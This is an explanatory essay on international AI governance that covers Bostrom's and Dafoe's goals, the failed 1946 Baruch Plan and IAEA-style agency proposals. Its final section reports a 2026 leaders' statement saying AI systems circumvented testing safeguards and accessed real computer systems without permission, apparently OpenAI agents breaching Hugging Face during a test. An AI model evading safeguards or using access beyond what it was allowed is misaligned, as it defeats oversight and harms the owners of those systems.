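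Universal benefit, one of the goals on the list, leads to a policy of sharing the gains from superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk that superintelligence will kill everyone, so they argue that fairness entitles her to part of the benefit. Nobody could compensate her after a catastrophe, so she can only be paid if superintelligence goes well.

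Even people who do not care about fairness have a selfish reason to agree to share the gains from superintelligence. Nobody knows who will build it, and extra wealth matters less to people the more they already have. Most people would therefore gain from a scheme that works like insurance, in which the winner pays something to everyone else. The agreement should be made before the result is known, because afterwards the winner has no reason to join.

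The scheme could also be cheap. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times the world's output in 2017. If the economy were 75 times larger, the same payment would take 5% of it. Growing that much requires slightly more than six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take more than two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that after human-level AI the economy might double every year or even every month.

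The resulting policy is an early, binding promise to give away a small share of output if the economy grows enormously. Bostrom and colleagues argue that, for an extremely rich state, giving 0.1% instead of nothing could matter more than giving 10% instead of 0.1%. The Windfall Clause, by O'Keefe and colleagues, later applied the common good principle to companies by proposing that they make such a promise by contract. The weak point is enforcement, since a winner with a decisive advantage might be able to break its promise without consequences.

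Bostrom and colleagues did not weight the twelve goals, so two people could accept them all and still disagree about almost any policy. Conditional stabilisation, for example, may require a single authority that can act against everyone, while continuity is meant to keep power from becoming too concentrated. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, could not tell what portion of the important goals the list covers, or why it was worth listing them so early. Bostrom and colleagues had said the list was incomplete and had left concrete proposals to later research.

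### Dafoe's questions about institutions

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe named this kind of work AI ideal governance and made it one of three parts, alongside the technical landscape and the politics of AI. It studies which goals and institutions would be best if states could cooperate well enough to build them. He gave two reasons for studying this before cooperation was in sight. Researchers need to know where they want to steer events, and rivals may find it easier to cooperate if they can agree on an appealing goal.

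Dafoe saw a tension between security and autonomy. To prevent disasters, a governing body might need central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. But states and individuals want to keep their freedom. Dafoe asked which arrangement would keep the world safe with the least intrusion, and whether several cooperating powers could manage it without concentrating authority in one place.

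Like the drafters of any constitution, he also asked who may make which decisions, under what conditions and by what voting rules, and who receives what information. If a joint AI project gave every state one vote, smaller states could outvote the United States and China, which would then have little reason to join. A veto for each of the two would protect them, but either could then block the response to an emergency.

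Dafoe also asked how to keep such a body from drifting from its purpose or being taken over by the wrong people. His worries ranged from totalitarian capture to tyranny of the majority. Countries have guarded against both with free elections, independent courts, constitutional rights, divided powers and federalism, so he wanted to recruit political scientists who study these safeguards. He thought the work should start early because AI companies face smaller versions of the same problems, and good rules are easier to adopt while the stakes are low. He admitted that ideal governance was the least developed part of his agenda.

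### Objections: whose goals, and whose power?

Some critics distrust the people who set these goals. In *Effective Altruism*, Mollie Gleiberman argues that the leaders and funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, use the prevention of existential risks to win acceptance for transhumanism, the project of using technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. Parts of the vector field paper fit her description. Bostrom and colleagues say progress matters partly because it could let humans settle space and live much longer, and they thank Shulman, Armstrong, Dewey and Tallinn, among others, for comments.

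But someone with no interest in space can still want safe AI and a share of the gains, so the objection does not defeat most of the list. Dafoe also wrote that proposals would have to make sense to people with very different worldviews, and his 2019 slides describe a survey with Baobao Zhang on how much the public trusted various actors to manage AI. This is only a partial reply, because a survey shows which actors people trust but does not let them choose the goals.

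A more damaging objection is that the method leaves out power politics. Bostrom and colleagues exclude any goal that would be bad for everyone if everyone followed it. For example, if two actors each have a stronger reason than usual to harm the other, attacking each other more is still no use as a shared goal, so Bostrom and colleagues leave it out. That is reasonable in a list of goals, but it removes the motives that make agreement difficult. Rendall and colleagues describe those motives: AI is harder to count than missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead, and each may fear that the balance is about to shift.

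Dafoe replied that a good enough model could help rivals escape the race if it was realistic and gave every powerful party a reason to keep to it. He thought it foolish to squabble over relative gains when the total gain was so large. That argument persuades people who mainly want to be rich. A government that fears conquest has to care about relative gains, because an agreement that doubles its wealth can still leave it defenceless if it makes its rival ten times stronger. Promises of money do not remove that fear, so a workable agreement would also have to limit what each side can do to the other.

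*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a global AI development project as one way to end a halt on AI development, but warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state. If the halt could not end until a particular state joined, that state would also gain great influence over how long the halt lasted. Under the plan, members could keep restricting the project only while they remained strong enough to enforce the restrictions.

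The safeguards on Dafoe's list have a similar limit. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the wider elite or the public. Courts and elections restrain rulers partly because rulers need other people to carry out their orders. Conditional stabilisation is meant to reduce the danger by reserving drastic powers for an emergency, but somebody would have to keep those powers ready and decide when the emergency had begun.

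### The questions that became designs

The goal of universal benefit led most directly to a specific design, the Windfall Clause, and by 2023 distributing benefits was one of the seven models in *International AI Institutions*. Bostrom's and Dewey's question about pooling research became the proposals for a CERN for AI and, later, the idea of a global development project as the way to end a halt in AI development.

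Conditional stabilisation took longer. According to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), few people had yet tried to draft concrete proposals for international rules on AI. Its draft treaty would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Dafoe's question about which outside agency could end a race led to more detailed designs, including those of Ho and colleagues, who cite the later study of the Baruch Plan that he wrote with Zaidi.

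Scholars made less progress on his constitutional questions. Five years after he asked about voting rules, *International AI Institutions* still listed the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question. None of its seven models is about the treatment of digital minds.

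## The Baruch Plan as a lesson for AI

Dewey's idea of a single international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI came from the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority, after which the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied how officials came to propose something so drastic and why it failed. Waqar Zaidi, a historian, had already studied attempts to put aviation under international control. Dafoe had asked in his 2018 agenda what could persuade great powers to give up a technology of this kind.

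### How the Authority would have worked

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt that an arms race was coming and urged the United States to open talks with the Soviet Union. He did not explain how international control would work. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush suggested that countries first share basic science, then open their mines and factories to UN inspectors, and that the United States finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

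In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission that would study international control of atomic energy. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet diplomats surprised the Americans by cooperating, but they insisted that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The most detailed American design followed in March 1946. It came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wrote most of it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would:

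- own and run all the world's uranium and thorium mines, and the plants that turn ore into fuel or bomb material
- operate its own reactors and laboratories, and study weapons as well as peaceful uses
- supply fuel to civilian power stations, which states could go on running themselves under its licences and inspections.

Oppenheimer's group did not trust inspection alone to stop countries from building bombs. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to notice small amounts of missing material, and a government that decided to build a bomb would already have the plants it needed. Under the report's scheme, only the Authority could run such plants, so a secret national plant would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. The group also wanted the Authority to stay at the forefront of research, because a body that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new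 threats. The Authority's plants would be spread across several countries so that no government could seize them all if the Authority collapsed.

The scheme relied on two technical assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The first was that uranium was rare enough to control at the mine. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, writes that by the 1950s uranium had proved too abundant for this. The second was that reactor fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with another isotope so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it, which would make it safe to leave power stations in national hands. Critics attacked this idea soon after the report came out, and denaturing has never worked as Oppenheimer hoped.

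### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch kept the Authority but made its terms tougher. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
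|---|---|---|---|
| Main step | The Authority owns all dangerous activities, including mining | The Authority owns only the most dangerous activities, and private firms keep mining and refining | A ban on making, holding or using atomic weapons |
| US bombs | Given up at the last stage | Given up only once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Penalties | Deliberately left out, to avoid suggesting mistrust | Swift punishment that no veto could block, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |

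The order of the steps mattered as much as the penalties. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its scientific progress and uranium supplies. The plan asked it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet plan had the opposite fault, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before there was a way to check that other countries were not building them.

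Neither side changed its position in the next six months. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union would use its veto in the Security Council. The Department of Energy considers the plan dead by early 1947, although diplomats kept up a token debate into 1948. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took on the inspections the plan had proposed but not the ownership.

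### What Zaidi and Dafoe found

Zaidi and Dafoe cover the years 1944 to 1951, with most of their detail on 1945 and 1946. They relied mainly on published histories, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, along with some original documents. Historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so the study is mostly about Washington. Because Zaidi and Dafoe see the episode as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, they draw little from the plan's failure and focus on how officials took in information, formed beliefs and changed their minds.

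They were struck that the plan got as far as it did. No other weapon in the 1940s prompted such a serious proposal for international control, and the plan would have placed heavier duties on countries than even the UN Charter did. They think it was taken seriously because people expected atomic bombs to destroy whole cities in the next war, because the last war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and because the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for control.

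Its support was broad, but some of it was weak or insincere. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted in 1944 to trade atomic information for concessions such as a freer Soviet society. By September 1945 he had dropped that demand, and just before he retired he proposed a simple agreement among the great powers. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials about to leave office, who risk little and may want a legacy. Other supporters hoped mainly to please the public and to blame Moscow if the talks failed. Baruch thought his plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a compromise. Even Oppenheimer gave up, and in 1947 asked the American delegate to withdraw from the negotiations.

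Secrecy did a great deal of damage. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and another senior scientist had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Groves could dismiss such critics by saying that they had not seen the secret evidence. Truman believed him, and a government that expects to keep its lead for twenty years has little reason to bargain it away. Military planners knew little more than the public. One plan from January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs for use against 17 Soviet cities, when the United States had only a handful.

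Public opinion influenced policy, but politicians and officials could steer it. Public pressure led Truman to commit to international control before his diplomats had got anything in return. In a September 1945 poll about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later only 17% favoured control through the Security Council, while 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use the bomb in war. In February 1946 someone, possibly Groves, told the press about a Soviet spy ring. Support for international control then fell, and support for a bill to put atomic energy under the military rose.

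Scientists had knowledge that everyone else lacked, and Oppenheimer had to teach the other members of his panel how atomic energy worked before they could write anything. But he made a bad impression on Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from later decisions. The scientists were unprepared when the spy story broke and when Truman handed the plan to Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should learn politics and find allies early, and that this may do more good than more research.

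Policy also depended on the personalities of the people who happened to be involved. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. He then spent months fighting over the veto, which Acheson and others considered irrelevant because, if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to give way.

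Cooperation also carried risks for both sides. Talks could reveal how few bombs the United States had. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike in the Soviet Union. The Soviet fear of this was reasonable, because some American and British public figures wanted to attack the Soviet programme before it succeeded. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back because the public was tired of war, the military had few bombs, and nobody knew where the targets were.

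They conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Oppenheimer put more of the blame on the American side. He called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and, according to Summerscales, thought the Americans should have approached the Soviet leadership directly. That seems unlikely to have changed Stalin's mind.

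Their practical advice about coalitions, secrecy and experts mostly concerns how a government comes to make a serious proposal. It is less useful for understanding how a rival comes to accept one, and the sources are also thinnest on that question. If Stalin would have refused any plan, better-informed officials and shrewder scientists might have produced a better American offer but the same result.

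### What the race for the bomb adds

Zaidi and Dafoe studied a single case, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, could compare several, because all five major powers in the Second World War tried to build a bomb. Only the United States succeeded before the war ended. Its programme spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in the three before, and at its peak employed almost one in every thousand Americans. Mistakes held others back. German scientists, for example, wrongly measured how well graphite slows neutrons, and so ruled out the kind of reactor that worked for the Americans.

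The most useful part of the report for anyone designing an international authority is Ord's argument that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might take decades or never work. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. An authority that takes over mines and factories still cannot make people forget that a technology works. In AI, the proof that a technology works is usually public, because companies sell their systems and advertise what they can do.

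Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the project. The second edition left out a sentence about a problem that can shut down reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

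Ord warned against using this history as a guide to AI. He expected companies and open academic work to play a larger part in AI than national programmes, and hoped that without a world war there might be less of a race.

### Three lessons from what came later

The 1946 plan failed, but states later negotiated many nuclear agreements. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear history about whether limits on military AI could work.

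The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon if states build them into institutions. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although many more could have built them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons is an older example. Summerscales points out that it had no means of enforcement, but it created a strong stigma, and the major powers mostly avoided using such weapons in the Second World War. But norms do not stop a determined government. Several countries that accepted help with peaceful nuclear technology later used it to build bombs.

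Maas also argues that organised communities of experts can start arms control. He cites a 1992 study in which the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how such groups developed the idea of nuclear arms control and spread it between countries. This fits what happened in 1946, when a panel led by a physicist produced the most serious plan. It also suggests that experts achieve more over many years than in a few months of crisis.

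Maas's third lesson comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complicated, fast-moving systems small failures will sometimes combine in ways no operator can foresee. In 1979, for example, a training tape made American warning computers falsely show a Soviet missile attack. Maas expects many military AI systems to fail in similar ways, so he thinks promises to keep them under "meaningful human control" offer little reassurance. This risk makes limits on AI more desirable but no easier to agree on, and a state that thinks its own systems are safe may not accept that the risk exists.

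### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The Authority depended on physical material, and an inventory can reveal when uranium has been stolen. Copying a trained AI model leaves nothing missing. The nearest equivalent of uranium in AI is compute, since training the most capable models takes very large numbers of chips. But a finished model can run on far fewer chips, and Ho and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls quickly. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on a scarcity of uranium that lasted only a few years. An AI treaty that relies on scarce chips would need a way to change its rules when chips become common.

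Nuclear material is also easier to inspect because its civilian and military uses leave different traces. *Governability by design*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of enrichment, since a bomb needs far more concentrated uranium-235 than a power station does. AI has no such marker, since the same model may write software for a bank or for an army. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which have many uses outside war. Supporters of design for governability would answer that engineers can choose to make a technology easier to govern. But the failure of denaturing shows the danger of basing a treaty on such a fix before anyone has shown that it works.

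AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. In 1946 the American government owned its bomb factories and could offer to hand them over. Private companies develop most AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected that to continue whatever governments do. A government would first have to take over or tightly regulate its own companies, which would lobby against it. But this obstacle is domestic. A state can send inspectors into companies on its own territory without a rival's permission, while Baruch needed Soviet consent to inspect sites in the Soviet Union. Getting a rival to believe the results is harder.

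The bomb had also destroyed two cities before governments began to negotiate over controlling it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that accident risks from AI are subtler and can sound far-fetched, and that future technologies may cause no comparable disaster before governments have to act. This weakens the case for expecting a Baruch Plan for AI. But Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement. By the time everyone could see the danger, the United States had the weapon, and it could not agree with the Soviet Union on who should move first. Zaidi and Dafoe think that more equal powers might have found a fairer bargain.

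An AI agreement made before any country has a decisive lead would avoid that problem, but governments would have to sign it based on a forecast. If they wait for proof, the leading country may have an advantage it refuses to give up. Bostrom and colleagues gave a similar reason for agreeing early to share the gains from superintelligence. An AI agreement would also be harder to keep stable than a nuclear one, because more warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful.

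Some people think nuclear history is a distraction, while others find the comparison with AI helpful. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes both views and observes that the comparison became popular again just as several nuclear treaties were collapsing. The strongest defence of the comparison is that nuclear arms control has by far the longest record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than fifty years, and only two major ones for other weapons since 1945. This is a good reason to study how inspectors did their work, but a weaker reason to copy the Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, which was never created and so has no record to study.

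The study by Zaidi and Dafoe was also read outside its small field. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended it during the debate that followed the release of ChatGPT. In January 2026 Summerscales drew on it to argue that secrecy creates the mistrust that makes control impossible. He quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, who asks whether AI is now where the bomb was in September 1945 and wants a large international coalition acting in good faith. The history only partly supports that hope, because openness would have reduced American mistakes but Stalin was not negotiating in good faith.

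*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* uses the nuclear case more modestly, as an example of similarly large stakes and a source of ideas, such as deterrence, that AI researchers already understand. It concedes that no historical analogy is perfect. Its call for researchers to take the lead has a precedent in the atomic scientists, whose experience should also make AI researchers careful about where they spend their effort. In 1946 American scientists put far more energy into the fight over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy at home than into examining the international plan. They won much of the domestic fight when Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission that August, but the plan they had first campaigned for was already failing at the UN.

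## Proposals for an inspection agency on the model of the IAEA

Governments have accepted the IAEA, a more modest body than the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, for almost seventy years. Between 2013 and 2021, several writers proposed a similar agency for AI.

### How the IAEA works

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the UN as an alternative to the Baruch Plan. It would spread nuclear material and expertise widely among states that promised not to seek a bomb. The IAEA opened four years later. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, describes a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons got access to the technology, and the nuclear powers got an assurance that they would not lose their military lead, at least for the time being.

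A state that accepts inspection signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. In the most common kind, the state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, much as a bank does with money. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. They weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The central calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

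Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then have 110 kg. If inspectors find 107 kg, they have to decide whether measurement errors could explain the missing 3 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

Inspectors' findings go to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states that meets five times a year. Chesterman points out that this is unusual, because most international organisations leave oversight to their full membership. The Board appoints the agency's head and judges whether states have kept their obligations. If a state has not, the Board can demand a remedy, withdraw the agency's help and report the state to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either. When the Board reported North Korea in 1993,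 the Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon.

The agency acquired these powers slowly:

- 1957: The IAEA's statute lets it inspect projects that it has supplied or that a state places under its supervision. Joining the agency does not oblige a state to accept inspectors.
- 1961: The Board adopts its first inspection rules, which cover only small reactors.
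- 1968: States conclude the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to.
- 1997: The Board approves the Additional Protocol, six years after the Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden a bomb programme from inspectors. It gives them more information and access to places a state has not declared, but each state chooses whether to sign.

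Safety rules developed in a similar way. The IAEA's safety standards do not bind its members, though many copy them into national law. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, states agreed a treaty that requires them to report such accidents, and several more safety treaties followed.

### Five designs for AI

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* found only a handful of studies on whether existing international law or the UN could handle risks of this size.

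In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate danger of catastrophe, and that AI would pose one later. The treaty would rest on the precautionary principle, which allows governments to restrict an activity before anyone has proved that it causes harm. A body of experts would assess the risks, and other provisions would cover laboratory safeguards, scientific publications and public participation.

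Wilson wanted an outside body partly because of the lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, over fears that it might destroy the Earth. Courts struggled to assess such a remote risk, and the scientists who assessed it for CERN had a possible conflict of interest. In a 2013 article published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, Wilson and Seth Baum considered giving the job to the UN Environment Programme, which already worked on biosafety and nanotechnology. But AI seemed to lie outside its mandate, so they thought a new body might be best.

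In 2018, Anand Ramamoorthy and Roman Yampolskiy proposed a treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Under their Benevolent AGI Treaty, states would develop AGI as a shared humanitarian project. A global watchdog would track AGI programmes and have the authority to halt unlawful ones, a power IAEA inspectors have never had.

In 2019, Reinmar Nindler proposed an enforcement agency backed by Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to impose sanctions or use force against threats to peace. The Council can bind even states that never signed an AI treaty. But the United States and China both have a veto, so the agency would be weakest against the two countries whose AI programmes matter most.

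Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, a British charity, preferred to start with a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the binding detail to later agreements called protocols. An AI Global Authority would carry out inspections, and a parliamentary assembly would supervise it.

The table compares these proposals with the IAEA and with Chesterman's agency, the most fully worked out of the five.

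| | What it restricts | Who inspects | Who decides | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, under the NPT | Diverting nuclear material to weapons, in states that have none | Agency inspectors | Board of Governors | Report to the Security Council |
| Wilson | Research that experts consider dangerous | Mainly states | A body of experts | States regulate or suspend the research |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy | Unlawful attempts to build AGI | A global watchdog | The watchdog, under the treaty | The watchdog halts the project |
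| Nindler | Unsafe AI | An enforcement agency | The Security Council, for coercive measures | Sanctions or force |
| Whitfield | Whatever states add in protocols | AI Global Authority | States, with a supervising assembly | Depends on the protocols |
| Chesterman | Three "red lines" | Mainly states, with help from the agency | Probably a board of member states | Graduated measures, and the Security Council in an emergency |

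### Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency

Chesterman proposed an agency to deal with a few red lines, meaning activities that no state should allow. He thought a global body to regulate AI in general was unrealistic and probably undesirable. Industry would write most technical standards, because it can update them faster than governments can pass laws, and states would legislate and enforce.

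He explained why the other two could not manage alone. In 1975 biologists meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed to limits on gene-splicing experiments, and the limits held. Almost all of them worked for public institutions, and a single meeting could include most of the world's leading researchers. AI developers are too numerous and too competitive to agree on limits this way, and their ethics boards can be a form of marketing. Google launched an external advisory council in March 2019 and closed it less than two weeks later.

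International law also leaves a gap. A state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other countries, and must warn them if harm is likely. If it has taken that care, it is not responsible for an accident caused by a private company. Under a 1972 treaty on space objects, by contrast, the launching state must pay for any damage they cause on the ground, however careful it was. States have agreed to no comparable rule for AI.

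Chesterman modelled his proposed agency's bargain on the IAEA's, which gives countries access to a technology in return for limits. The nuclear powers negotiated while they still had a monopoly but knew that it would end. Countries that lead in AI might similarly decide that a world in which everyone has autonomous weapons is too unstable, and offer the same bargain. He compared Eisenhower's slogan, "Atoms for Peace", to "AI for Good", the name of a series of conferences that the UN's telecommunications agency has held since 2017.

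The leading states might also want privileges, as the nuclear powers did. His precedent for a small concession is smallpox. After doctors eradicated the disease, laboratories destroyed every known stock of the virus except those in the United States and Russia. The official reason was that these two countries had the most secure laboratories, but the exception also reflected Cold War politics.

The agency's authority would cover three red lines:

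- weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control
- AI systems that pose a real risk of becoming impossible to control or contain
- AI systems that nobody can trace to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer.

On the second of these, Chesterman saw no immediate danger in 2021. He expected states to accept the principle that people must stay in control, and then to review periodically whether progress towards general AI called for limits on research. Periodic reviews suit slow progress, but in the race that Shulman and Armstrong feared, the decisive steps could happen between reviews.

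To make AI systems traceable, Chesterman proposed requiring a digital signature in each system's code and forbidding its removal, much as aircraft carry transponders that identify them. He rejected a worldwide register because it might have to include every computer program. IAEA members had resisted even a shared database of nuclear material, fearing that it would expose commercial secrets or make them responsible if terrorists used their material. Sophisticated criminals would evade the signature rule, so the agency would also gather and share evidence about rogue systems, as the IAEA has done for smuggled nuclear material since 1995. Chesterman admitted that tracing the people behind such systems might be impossible.

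In an emergency, states would notify the agency, and it would help coordinate the response. Chesterman did not expect them to do so promptly, since the Soviet government at first said nothing about Chernobyl. He predicted that if states had not accepted a duty to notify before the first true AI emergency, they would probably accept one soon after it.

He again looked to the IAEA for the agency's structure, since its Board's small size has helped it to work effectively. The Board's early members were often heads of nuclear agencies who promoted nuclear power. Diplomats concerned with budgets and the spread of weapons later replaced them. He wanted an expert AI agency that would also involve industry and academia. Involving industry creates an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to share the outlook of the firms they oversee. He thought independent regulators and limits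 on withholding information from them would reduce this risk.

He accepts weak powers for the agency in exchange for wide membership. He calls the weakness of international law "a feature, not a bug", because stricter laws attract fewer states. But his account of the agency's authority includes no equivalent of material accounting, so it is not clear what an inspector would measure on a visit to an AI company.

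### Objections to the comparison

Inspectors who check for missing material would not detect the theft of an AI model, because copying it leaves the original in place. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made a version of this argument in an interview for Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He thought an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification is "technically practically impossible". Governments keep advanced work secret, he said, and the technology has both civilian and military uses and spreads quickly into a huge number of other systems.

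Counting chips would reveal large training runs, but not people running copies of a model. Chesterman's signatures are meant to help with copies, but whoever steals the code can try to remove them. An agency would therefore have to act before dangerous models spread.

Another problem is that the IAEA gained its powers slowly. Forty years passed between its statute and the Additional Protocol, while AI companies release new models every few months. But the agency's powers grew in jumps after shocks. States adopted the accident-reporting treaty five months after Chernobyl, for example. This is a reason to set up a weak agency early, so that states can strengthen it after a shock. That argument holds only if people can recover from the first serious AI accident, as they could from Chernobyl and from the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

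A harder problem is whom the agency would inspect. The IAEA's authority over most countries comes from the NPT, which those countries accepted because they gained technology and could see their neighbours making the same promise. The nuclear powers joined without having to open all their facilities. The most advanced AI work takes place largely in the United States and China, so an AI agency that exempted the leaders would miss the main danger. It would need to inspect the strongest states from the start, which the IAEA was never able to insist on. Ramamoorthy, Yampolskiy and Nindler proposed agencies with strong powers, but the strongest states would still have to agree to them.

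Even weaker states can leave an inspection agency. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* reports that North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974, expelled its inspectors and left in 1994. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, said in 2019 that budget cuts and easier access to nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have suggested a different incentive to join. In an October 2026 commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets depend on safety testing and independent audits. This would be a larger version of the Brussels Effect. It would not cover military projects either, so it cannot replace an agreement between the leading powers.

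Some critics worry about who would profit from the rules. When OpenAI's leaders first called for an IAEA-like body in May 2023, the technology ethicist Ravit Dotan reported concern among smaller companies that regulation might only suit bigger firms, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Large companies can spread the cost of audits over far more sales. OpenAI proposed exempting models below a threshold of ability or computing power. That protects small developers at first, but as training gets cheaper, more of them will cross any fixed threshold. Raising it to spare them would let through systems the agency was created to check. A similar worry is that an AI treaty could divide states into haves and have-nots, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons.

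### The proposals of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 heads of government were discussing the idea. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained access to real computer systems without permission. They were probably referring to the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test that July.

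The statement has three requests:

- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability.

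Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from twenty countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). LaForge and Orr were counting on India and Japan for their plan. More than thirty countries had joined by October, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook.

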